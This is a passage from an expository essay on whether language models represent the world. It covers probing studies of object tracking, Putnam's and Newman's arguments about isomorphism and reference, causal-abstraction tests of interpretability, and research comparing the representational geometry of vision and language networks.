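Tang and colleagues found that language models use a different method on the boxes task. They probed CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion parameters, at the last word before its answer. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes identified the right box less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%). They correctly classified whether an object was in the box in question almost 90% of the time (chance is 50%). The network seems to gather the relevant facts only when the answer requires them. Tang and colleagues suggest that their result differs from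 the one on rearrangements because their texts name each object, so the network can look it up.

They also found that CodeLlama handles "remove" by marking the object as removed, regardless of which box it was in. The original task does not expose this flaw, because each object is in only one box. So they wrote texts that put one pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, with an instruction to remove the pill from Box 0. CodeLlama wrongly left the pill out of Box 3 in 56% of cases, and Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, did so in 27%. Erasing the mark from the hidden states made the models include the pill again in about three-quarters of these failures. Neither language model is recent, and the larger one made fewer mistakes, so newer ones may not share the flaw. But the case shows that a language model can pass a standard test without tracking the situation the text describes.

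In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, the decoder did much of the tracking of people and objects. A linear probe of the hidden state at the end of each sentence located objects correctly only 42.0% of the time. A second decoder predicted where each person was and who held each object, and applied the rule that an object is wherever its holder is. It scored 98.1% when it could also use each hidden state to judge what had changed since the previous sentence. A decoder with the same rule but no such links between sentences scored 46.2%. The hidden states at the ends of sentences thus seem to carry information about the latest event, which the decoder combines across sentences. The network could still hold a fuller description elsewhere, such as in the hidden states for other words.

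Whether this counts as a "world model" depends on how much one expects of such a model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes Andreas's scale, which ranks models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table has only fixed answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be later. A simulator that includes gravity can answer what would happen if the sun were heavier. Mitchell suggests that language models that follow stories are like orreries, because they track changes without representing the wider causes. The comparison fits the questions they can answer, but an orrery passes through every position in turn, which CodeLlama apparently does not.

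### What each theory would conclude

If a probe recovers from T5's hidden states that the third beaker is empty, and changing those states changes the next instruction, then in model-theoretic terms the network has encoded the truth value of a proposition. This is only a small part of representing an information state. Alchemy never leaves a beaker's contents uncertain, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks involve no interesting quantification. Someone who accepts dynamic semantics might find the later evidence of encoded changes more significant, and would describe CodeLlama's mistake about the pill as applying the wrong update.

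A situation semanticist could compare the hidden states for one beaker to a partial situation, which specifies what that beaker contains but not what the others contain. As with the fictional chest, the conventions of English would have to link those states to what the text describes.

For an inferentialist, it matters most that T5 mostly stops generating instructions that make no sense for an empty beaker, because drawing the right consequences from "empty" is part of knowing what it means. By the same standard, CodeLlama has an imperfect grasp of "remove". Another result fits the theory that meaning consists of relations among expressions. When Li and colleagues described the beakers' contents to the probe with numerical codes instead of English sentences, its accuracy on BART fell from 75.0% to 45.7%. The hidden states for a beaker therefore match the network's encoding of sentences about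 the beaker better than a list of amounts and colours.

Bender and Koller could accept the measurements and still deny that T5 knows what "beaker" means, because nothing connects its hidden states to beakers. Jin and Rinard's robot programs are a harder case for them, because the meaning of such a program is how it changes a grid, and the training text contained grids as well as programs. Bender and Koller could reply that the network was therefore trained on both sides of the relation it had to learn, whereas text about beakers supplies only the words.

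## Whether isomorphism fixes what is represented

When a probe recovers the contents of a beaker from T5's hidden states, it shows a structural correspondence between states and situations. Two arguments from twentieth-century philosophy count against the view that the states represent those situations because the two match. Hilary Putnam argued that a language that matches the world in one way also matches it in many others, and Max Newman argued that some match is almost always available. Researchers have since obtained similar results for neural networks.

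### The permutation argument

Putnam presented the model-theoretic argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) to attack the idea that words correspond to mind-independent things in a single correct way. In the version summarised in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, "cat" might apply to cherries instead of cats.

Take a logical model whose domain consists of Oslo, Paris and Rome, with an interpretation I that assigns each name to its own city. Let π be a permutation, a one-to-one pairing of the domain with itself, that sends Oslo to Paris, Paris to Rome and Rome to Oslo. A second interpretation, J, replaces every object in I with the one π sends it to:

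| Expression | Interpretation I | Interpretation J |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | Oslo | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Oslo |
| "north of" | (Oslo, Paris), (Oslo, Rome), (Paris, Rome) | (Paris, Rome), (Paris, Oslo), (Rome, Oslo) |

"Oslo is north of Paris" is still true under J, because the names now refer to Paris and Rome, and (Paris, Rome) is one of J's pairs. "Rome is north of Oslo" is still false, because (Oslo, Paris) is not one of them.

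The proof that this works for every sentence follows Tarski's definition of truth:

- **Simple sentences.** J(R) contains exactly the pairs that π produces from I(R), and π never sends two objects to the same one. So (I(*a*), I(*b*)) belongs to I(R) if and only if (π(I(*a*)), π(I(*b*))) belongs to J(R). The same holds for variables if π is also applied to their values.
- **"Not" and "and".** The truth value depends only on the truth values of the parts, which have not changed.
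- **"Something".** If φ is true under I when x has the value *d*, then φ is true under J when x has the value π(*d*). Conversely, every object in the domain is π(*d*) for some *d*, so any value that makes φ true under J comes from one that makes it true under I.

*Model-theory v. fictionalism* states the general result that any non-trivial theory with a logical model has a second, distinct model that has the same domain and is isomorphic to the first. Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, argues that the mathematics is too elementary for Putnam's opponents to reject. They have to explain instead what makes one interpretation the intended one.

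Specifying the possible worlds in which each sentence is true does not determine what its words refer to. If π rearranges the objects in the same way at every world, and the words are reinterpreted to match, each sentence remains true in exactly the same worlds as before.

Meaning postulates don't help either because, as Zimmermann notes, any isomorphic copy of an admissible logical model is also admissible. Theorists can add postulates until only the intended logical model and its copies remain, but postulates cannot exclude the copies. Some semanticists suggest distinguishing names by their bearers, so that one "John" can refer only to Johnny. Zimmermann points out that this is inconsistent with the method, because some copies assign the name to someone else.

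### Newman's objection

Newman, a mathematician, was responding in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who held that people can know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose a relation R holds among the members of one set, and A is any other set with the same number of members. Choose any one-to-one pairing *f* between the two sets, and define a relation R* on A as follows:

R*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) if and only if R(*x*, *y*)

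The pairing is now an isomorphism, but only because of how R* was defined. For example, pair Oslo with a fork, Paris with a knife and Rome with a spoon, and let R* consist of (fork, knife), (fork, spoon) and (knife, spoon). Under R*, the cutlery has the same structure as the cities under "north of". Someone who learns that *some* relation gives the cutlery this structure learns only how many pieces there are.

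In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument, but the two arguments differ. Newman's shows that a match exists, whereas Putnam's permutation argument starts from a match and shows that it is not the only one. Finding a match that could easily have failed to exist answers Newman, but it leaves open Putnam's question of why that match fixes what the states are about. Both arguments construct a relation to fit, so most replies try to limit which relations or mappings are allowed.

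### Probes and held-out cases

A version of Newman's problem arises whenever researchers train a probe. Suppose a linear probe outputs a number, such as a latitude. If each hidden state were a single number, the probe would be a straight line, which can fit any values at two different points. If each were two numbers, the probe would be a plane, which can fit any values at three points that do not lie on a line. In general, a probe of *d*-dimensional hidden states has *d* + 1 adjustable quantities (*d* weights and a constant). A probe of 768-dimensional hidden states can therefore fit any values for 769 of them, provided they are in general position, meaning that none lies in the flat space through the others.

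Suppose a network's hidden states for Oslo, Paris and Rome are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The formula 60 − 11*x* − 18*y* gives the cities' approximate latitudes of 60, 49 and 42 degrees. But the formula 7 + 493*x* + 24*y* fits the arbitrary numbers 7, 500 and 31 just as well, so a perfect fit to the training examples is no evidence that the network represents latitude.

Held-out cases do provide evidence. If the hidden state for Madrid is (0.5, 0.8), the first formula predicts a latitude of 40.1, close to the true value of about 40. The researcher chose the formula before seeing Madrid and could not choose Madrid's latitude. If Madrid has also been given an arbitrary number, the second formula will predict it only by luck.

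Success on many held-out cities thus answers Newman's objection for this probe. It also rules out most permutations, since a probe trained on latitudes shuffled randomly among cities would do badly on new ones. But it doesn't rule out systematic alternatives. A probe for how far south a city is would do equally well, and one for average temperature might do nearly as well. Williams warns that a network's correspondence with one structure may be an artefact of its correspondence with another structure, which better explains what the network does.

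### Matching networks to algorithms

Interventions might seem a stricter test than probing, because the network must behave correctly when its hidden states are changed. Researchers often interpret interventions using causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm.

One standard task is to decide whether (*x*₁ = *x*₂) = (*x*₃ = *x*₄), that is, whether two pairs both contain matching items or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two answers. To look for the answer for the first pair inside a network, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a hidden state in new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to that answer. As in activation patching, they copy the assigned coordinates from one run of the network to another, then convert the result back to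 the original coordinates. The network should then produce the output that the algorithm would if its answer for the first pair were replaced with the one from the other run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that produce the right output.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes trivial if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex. A perfect map then exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

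1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that a hidden state still contains all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can then treat each case separately and send it to a hidden state that gives the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

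They also showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs, linear maps did noticeably worse at the network's third layer, which might suggest that the intermediate answers are no longer stored there. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. A complex map achieved more than 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights. One proposed algorithm, which starts by copying the first item, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, apparently because even the non-linear maps were not powerful enough.

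A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then picks the other person. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, although those models could not do the task.

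These perfect scores came from held-out examples, so held-out testing is not always enough. The test examples used the same names as the training examples, and accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names. The mapping had apparently learned to handle particular names rather than a general feature of how the network works. A held-out test shows generalization only to the extent that the test cases differ from the training cases, and that difference matters more when the mapping is powerful.

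*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem with an older debate. Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose definition of implementation, ordinary physical objects implement computations that nobody would normally attribute to them. Philosophers such as David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must preserve the causal relations between a computation's parts. The theorem raises a stronger version of the problem because the maps do preserve those relations.

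The paper accepts that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but denies that this always explains its behaviour. Suppose a child learns to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child does this by judging whether the items in each pair are the same, we would expect the child to handle pairs of arrows too. An algorithm found through a contrived map gives no reason to expect such generalisation, because nothing ensures that new inputs will produce the right intermediate states. This is a good reason to prefer explanations that generalise, though it does not show that only one explanation will.

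Putnam's permutation has a causal counterpart. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes how a one-to-one translation can re-express a causal system in new variables and carry over any abstraction of the original system to the new one. Causal structure alone therefore does not determine which variables are the real ones.

### Natural relations

Lewis's reply to Putnam begins with how descriptions can fix what words refer to. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because the other words in the description already refer to things. This method cannot work for all words at once. If the only requirement is that our whole theory be true, almost any world will satisfy almost any theory under some interpretation, so the theory could hardly ever be false. Lewis finds this incredible and concludes that something else must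 constrain reference.

Putnam replied that any statement of the constraint would be just more theory, open to reinterpretation like the rest. If someone proposes that "Oslo" refers to the city that causes people to use the name, Putnam can reinterpret "causes". Lewis answered that the interpretation has to *conform* to the constraint, not merely make a statement of it true. If causes do fix reference, they do so whatever anyone says about them. Lewis's answer seems right, although it doesn't identify the constraint.

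Lewis proposes that some things and classes are more eligible than others to be what words refer to, because they reflect objective similarities and differences in nature. Silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, metal things form a more eligible class than green things, and all three are far more eligible than a random assortment. An object made up of the coffee in a cup, a sparrow and a shoe is a poor candidate, though people can still refer to it. The best interpretation balances the eligibility of the referents against the truth of the theory.

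This helps with cases such as swapping "cat" and "mouse". Cats are no more natural a kind than mice, but if each word took the other's extension, words such as "chases" and "squeaks" would need contrived new extensions to keep the same sentences true.

Naturalness is less helpful with only three cities. In interpretation J, "north of" ranks Paris before Rome and Rome before Oslo, which is their order from furthest to least far west-south-west, so J uses an ordinary direction. Each of the six possible orders of these cities matches some direction on a flat map. With more cities, most permutations do require an unnatural relation. Ten cities have 3,628,800 possible orders, and directions on a flat map can produce at most 90 of them.

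In a 768-dimensional space of hidden states, for any ordering of up to 769 points in general position, some direction puts the points in that order. The claim that a property lies along a direction therefore rules out little without a lot of data. Even with enough data, north is no more natural than south, so something else must determine which one is represented.

### Fixing the network's distances

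Søgaard answers Newman by arguing that matches between language models and the world are not trivial, because the distance measure on the model's side is fixed as cosine distance, so researchers cannot invent a new one whenever they need it.

However, Newman's construction works even if only one of the two relations can be chosen freely. Given any fixed pattern of distances among hidden states, one can define a relation on the cutlery in a drawer that matches it. The relation in the world must therefore be fixed too. It usually is, since researchers choose something like geographical distance or people's similarity ratings before they compare, and a close match is then a real discovery about the network. But the researchers' choice doesn't explain why the network's states are about that relation rather than another with the same structure. Søgaard adds that a world model consists, by definition,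 of *interpretable* relations, which excludes contrived ones. This resembles Lewis's constraint, except that the standard is what people find interpretable.

He also suggests that world models avoid the usual problems because they are homomorphisms at best, not isomorphisms. This seems backwards, because every isomorphism is also a homomorphism. If isomorphisms are easy to find, homomorphisms are at least as easy to find.

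Cosine distance may not be entirely fixed either. Suppose the hidden states for "chest" and "crate" are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. In a simple network, one could multiply the second number in every hidden state by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on that number by 10. Every output would stay the same, but the cosine would fall to 0.10. Many language models rescale their hidden states between layers, which makes such changes harder to compensate for. Still, a better reason to focus on a distance is that the network's processing depends on it, and Søgaard thinks this is true of cosine distance.

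Søgaard distinguishes strong referential semantics, which concerns the world itself, from weak referential semantics, which concerns some representation of the world, such as the output of an image-recognition network. He claims that the evidence supports at least the weak kind, so his conclusion is also more modest than it first appears.

### Structures without symmetries

If "north of" keeps its ordinary meaning, the three cities cannot be swapped. Any one-to-one mapping of the cities onto themselves that preserves the relation must send the northernmost city to itself, and likewise the other two, so the structure has no symmetry other than the identity.

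Suppose four hidden states form a ring, and a researcher wants to match them to the four seasons using only the relation *next to*. The first state can be paired with any of the four seasons, and one of its neighbours with either of the two adjacent seasons. These choices determine the other two pairings, so 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 possible matches preserve the relation. If the match must also preserve *comes just after*, only the 4 rotations remain. If it must preserve *warmer than* as well, and no two seasons are equally warm, only one match remains.

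In general, two isomorphic structures can be matched in exactly as many ways as either has symmetries, counting the trivial one. This is why researchers can sometimes match two sets of representations without any paired examples. It also makes the permutation problem much smaller, because once a few relations are fixed, the structure can determine what thousands of individual states correspond to.

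But Putnam would not grant that "north of" keeps its ordinary meaning. The permutation changes the relation along with the cities, so the symmetry reply only works if something else has already fixed the relation. A structure that matches one domain in only one way can also match another domain. For example, three hidden states in a row match Oslo, Paris and Rome in only one way, but the same is true of three people of different heights. Such coincidences are less likely when the structure is larger and more irregular, but they are still possible.

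### Limiting the mapping

A further reply is to allow only simple mappings, which has worked well in practice. Earlier researchers studying a network trained on the two-pair task could not match the algorithm to groups of individual neurons, but succeeded after rotating the space of hidden states, a linear change. When Sutter and colleagues followed a Pythia model through training, an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start, whereas the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The linear map's accuracy therefore seems to have reflected something the network had learned.

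One reason to favour linear maps, besides their simplicity, is that each layer of a network begins largely by computing weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information in linear form. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can encode a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length, which a linear map cannot separate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, but one could still turn up. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss what a network represents, but if they loosen the limit too much, they can find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues favour linear maps in this case, but admit that they cannot formally justify the preference.

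The same trade-off arose with probes. Researchers proposed controlling for a probe's ability to memorise, reporting its accuracy at each level of complexity, or preferring the probe that gives the shortest total description of the data. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved. Accuracy alone is also not enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is a perfectly faithful but useless interpretation of itself.

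Even simple mappings may not single out one interpretation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that did the task perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. These interpretations used only simple mappings, which divided a single neuron's values into those that count as true and those that count as false.

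The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse approach, starting with an algorithm and using interventions to search for it in the network. They tested two algorithms on the original network and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would solve the problem, since two quite different explanations may differ in size by a single neuron.

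These networks are tiny, and the richer tasks of a language model may leave fewer alternatives. The counts also include cases where the same algorithm matches different parts of the network, which may reflect redundancy more than disagreement about content. But other cases assign different logical steps to the same neurons. The same activity would then mean "at least one input is true" on one interpretation and something else on another, and both interpretations would fit everything the network does on the task.

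## Matching structure between language models and perception

With a powerful enough mapping, researchers can find almost any algorithm in a network. They can avoid this problem by fitting no mapping and comparing only the distances among one network's states with those among another's, or with the differences people perceive among the things described.

The method came out of a dispute about meaning. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a network's states get their meaning from their positions in the space of its activations, so that two concepts are alike if they lie close together. Fodor and Lepore called this state-space semantics. They accused it of holism and also asked how anyone could tell whether two people's concepts lie in the same space. If the spaces must have the same dimensions, and each dimension stands for a property, someone first has to establish that a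 dimension in one person's space means the same as a dimension in the other's, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't have to match. On their view, points in two networks represent the same thing if each stands in the same distance relations to the other points in its own network. They tested this by correlating the two networks' tables of pairwise distances, much as in representational similarity analysis.

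Suppose network A has two hidden units and represents "red" as (0, 0), "orange" as (3, 0) and "blue" as (3, 4). Networks B and C have one hidden unit each. B represents the three words as 1, 2 and 5, and C as 1, 5 and 2.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| orange and blue | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| red and blue | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The distances in A differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and those in B by −1.67, 0.33 and 1.33. Multiplying these differences row by row and adding the products gives 3. Dividing that by √(2 × 4.67), where 2 and 4.67 are the sums of the squared differences, gives a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between A and C is −0.98. Rotating a network's space or doubling all its distances would change neither correlation.

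Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the light measurements in four ways, as if for species with different eyes, and trained five networks on each encoding. They then measured the distances between each network's hidden-unit activations for different samples. These distances correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 across three of the encodings. Correlations with the fourth encoding, which replaced the measurements with serial numbers, were somewhat lower.

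This is a good answer to the objection that two such spaces can't be compared. It is weaker evidence that systems with very different experience will agree, because the inputs in the three encodings were already correlated (from about 0.6 to nearly 1) and all the networks learned the same five labels.

### Colours, places and dates

Text-only language models are a harder test because they have never received light measurements. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared the hidden states that BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA produce for colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. Both a comparison of distances and a linear mapping showed a statistically significant correspondence, though Williams describes it as modest. It was closer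 for warm colours than for cool ones.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama 2 and Pythia models tens of thousands of news headlines and names of places, historical figures and artworks, and trained linear probes to predict locations or dates from the models' internal states. With the largest Llama 2 model, the probe accounted for about 90% of the variation in the coordinates of held-out places around the world. The states for events tended to be in chronological order along the direction that the probe found for time.

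When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries from the training data, the probes did worse, tending to place a held-out country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. The network therefore seems to supply much of the relative layout, while the probe learns from its labels how to convert that layout into latitude and longitude.

### Rotated and scrambled worlds

A network could also have memorised such facts one at a time, since web pages often give the colour code for a word like "red". In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick designed a test to rule this out. They prompted GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with a few examples of a word and what it stood for, such as a colour code or a direction on a grid drawn in text, then tested the models on related words.

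Some versions of the experiment rotated the world, so that "north" labelled east and "east" labelled south. Someone who knows how the directions are related can work out the other labels from one of them. Other versions scrambled the labels, so that learning what "north" stands for doesn't help with working out "east". The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, generalised to new words in the rotated worlds but did much worse in the scrambled ones. Smaller models did poorly in all versions.

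The large model had evidently learned relations among the words that it could apply to an unfamiliar arrangement. But these relations are the same in every rotated world, so the model needed the examples to identify the rotation.

### Matching without examples

Unsupervised matching uses no paired examples. Suppose network B has states 1, 2 and 5, and nobody knows which word produced which state. There are six ways to pair these states with "red", "orange" and "blue" in network A. The right pairing gives a correlation of 0.98 between the two networks' distances, and the next best gives 0.65, so the distances alone identify the words.

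In general, let *D* and *E* be two tables of distances on the same scale. The task is to find the pairing π that minimises

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *E*π₍ᵢ₎π₍ⱼ₎)²

where the sum covers every pair of items *i* and *j*. Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. It quickly becomes too large to solve by trying everything, since 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings. If the structure has symmetries, several pairings will also fit equally well.

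Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, used this kind of matching to answer the argument from holism. In their example, Joan believes that mushrooms grow from spores and John believes that they grow from seeds, yet both seem to have a concept of mushrooms. Their program, ABSURDIST, avoids the objection that similar concepts presuppose shared beliefs, because it needs only the similarities between concepts *within* each person's system. It has a unit for every possible pairing of one of Joan's concepts with one of John's. Units strengthen each other when their pairings preserve these similarities, and weaken each other when they match one concept to two.

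In the simulations, the program could find the right pairings when the second system was a noisy copy of the first. This shows that internal relations can be enough when two systems share a structure, but it does not show that any two real systems share one. Indiana University's *Making Comparisons* adds that external information about some of the concepts can greatly improve the translation. Goldstone and Rogosky therefore hold that relations among concepts and connections to the world support each other as sources of meaning.

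*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews attempts to match real words and images. In one, by Aho and colleagues, a program was given some word–image pairs and had to match two new words with two new images. It was right about 80% of the time when given pairs for 21 concepts and about 90% when given pairs for 83, where chance is 50%. Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs. With ten categories, few enough to try every pairing, they matched vision and language networks with up to 100% accuracy. Their unsupervised image classifier was right 51.1% of the time on another ten-category task, where chance is 10%.

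Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object in *Back into Plato's Cave* that blind matching has worked only in restricted settings, such as selections of 100 image categories, and does not scale to realistic collections of images and captions.

Matching text with text works better. Jha and colleagues (2025) translated vectors between text encoders without paired examples, the original text or access to the encoder that produced the vectors. Their method maps a vector into a shared space and then into the second encoder's space. It is trained partly to recover roughly the original vector after translating it there and back. The cosine similarity between a translated vector and the correct one was as high as 0.92, and the translated vectors retained enough information to reconstruct some of the text. However, both encoders had learned from text, so the result does not show what structure they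 share with perception.

Søgaard draws a stronger conclusion from similar work on translation, in which programs can extract a bilingual dictionary by matching the geometry of two languages' word vectors. He argues that this would be impossible if language models had learned only syntax and inferential relations, so they must have at least weak referential semantics. I do not think this follows, because if English and Italian words have similar networks of relations, a program can match those networks without any information about what the words refer to. Goldstone and Rogosky used the same kind of successful matching to defend the view that concepts depend on one another.

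Matching might still extend reference from one system to another. Ramidi and Scharp imagine giving Bender and Koller's octopus a camera. The octopus could compute vectors for its images, match them with the vectors for the islanders' words, and work out which word goes with coconuts even if it had never seen one. This would show that a learner doesn't need to observe words and things together. But the octopus needs the camera, which a text-only language model lacks.

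### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, which here correspond to images and texts. They expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

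They also give a mathematical argument, based on pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If "red" and "orange" each occur in 10% of passages, they should occur together in 1% by chance. If they occur together in 4%, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. Under certain conditions, the dot products of their vectors equal the PMI, apart from a constant. If every event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either, then images and descriptions have the same PMI. A network trained on the images would therefore learn the same geometry as one trained on the descriptions.

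Real images and texts do not meet this condition. Huh and colleagues note that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse. But in the simpler domain of colour, they found that representations based on co-occurrence in images had roughly the same layout as those learned from text, and that both resembled human colour perception.

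Huh and colleagues ran their main test on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision network and the ten captions nearest to its own caption according to a language model. The score was the fraction of these neighbors that belonged to the same pairs, so two in common would give 0.2. Better language models generally matched vision networks more closely, but the average score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance and a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

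*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem. If two kinds of data depict the same world, and the training pairs in each relate the same states of that world, the networks' solutions coincide up to a rotation. The paper also reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 for agreement with vision, while a language model with 72 billion scored 0.154. The smaller encoder was trained on text that accompanied images on the web, so a network's training data and method can matter more than its size.

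### How much structure is shared

Some of the apparent agreement between networks comes from how it is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity scores rise when networks have more dimensions, even if their states are unrelated. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which items were matched across networks and measured how high the scores rose by chance. After this correction, the trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared. Significant agreement remained on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

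Similarity can have causes other than learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on one common measure of similarity to each other, while trained models scored 0.612. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the networks' shared architecture.

Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language networks agree less about which items are neighbours as the collection grows. In a small collection, a picture of a car may be closest to the only other picture of a car, and its caption will be closest to that picture's caption. In a large one, the nearest picture may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes a car of the same make. With ten neighbours, the agreement score fell from 0.135 for 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 for 15 million. Two vision networks, or two language networks, still scored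 between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the score for images and text stayed stable. This suggests that vision and language networks agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100–250 words, so detail missing from the captions did not fully explain the differences.

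Vision and language networks partly match even on details. Within single image categories, their match was 77–85% as close as the match between two vision networks. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also concludes that the two kinds of network share subtle distinctions that people make.

Researchers disagree about whether better language models are still moving closer to vision. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off for recent models when they measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models and found that it depends on the captions:

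| Captions | Correlation between a model's test score and its agreement with vision |
|---|---|
| Short synthetic captions | 0.26 |
| Short, noisy Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| Detailed captions written by people | 0.66 |
| The detailed captions cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

Caption quality therefore matters more than length. Agreement with vision was also related to scores on a science test but not on a mathematics test. With the better captions, agreement between the best-matched vision and language networks was above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. These comparisons used 1,024 pairs of captions and visual inputs and ten nearest neighbours, so they concern the coarse structure that Koepke and colleagues also found.

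Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that greater scale will not remove the remaining differences. An exact linear map between two spaces requires every linear relation among vectors in the first to hold in the second. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in one space, it must do so in the other. Gideoni and colleagues tested 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", by computing *queen* − *king* + *man* and checking whether "woman" was among the ten nearest concepts. For vision networks, they represented each concept by the average vector of its pictures. Text encoders succeeded more than 75% of the time, and vision networks less than 45%.

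This is strong evidence against a perfect linear match, but weaker evidence against an approximate one, particularly for things that are easy to photograph, since many of the analogies involve countries and cities, which are not. Some difference will probably remain, because pictures with similar captions can look different. In one of their examples, the captions for two pictures of small birds on branches had a cosine similarity of 0.97, while the pictures had a cosine similarity of −0.06.

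### What the shared structure reflects

Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks trained on different kinds of data share a structure, but deny that it reveals the fundamental nature of reality. English "dragon" and Portuguese "dragão" have similar places among the words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, although there are no dragons. Some words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe how things seem to us. The same water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled.

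These examples show that networks can share a structure that doesn't belong to fundamental reality. They count less against a modest version of the Platonic hypothesis. Huh and colleagues define their statistical model by the probabilities of the events that produce our observations, and they allow an event to be whatever links a picture to its caption. People's drawings and stories of dragons are events of this kind.

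Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared structure to human experience. People encounter mountains and trails together, so they write about and photograph them together. Text and images contain similar patterns because both derive from the same experiences.

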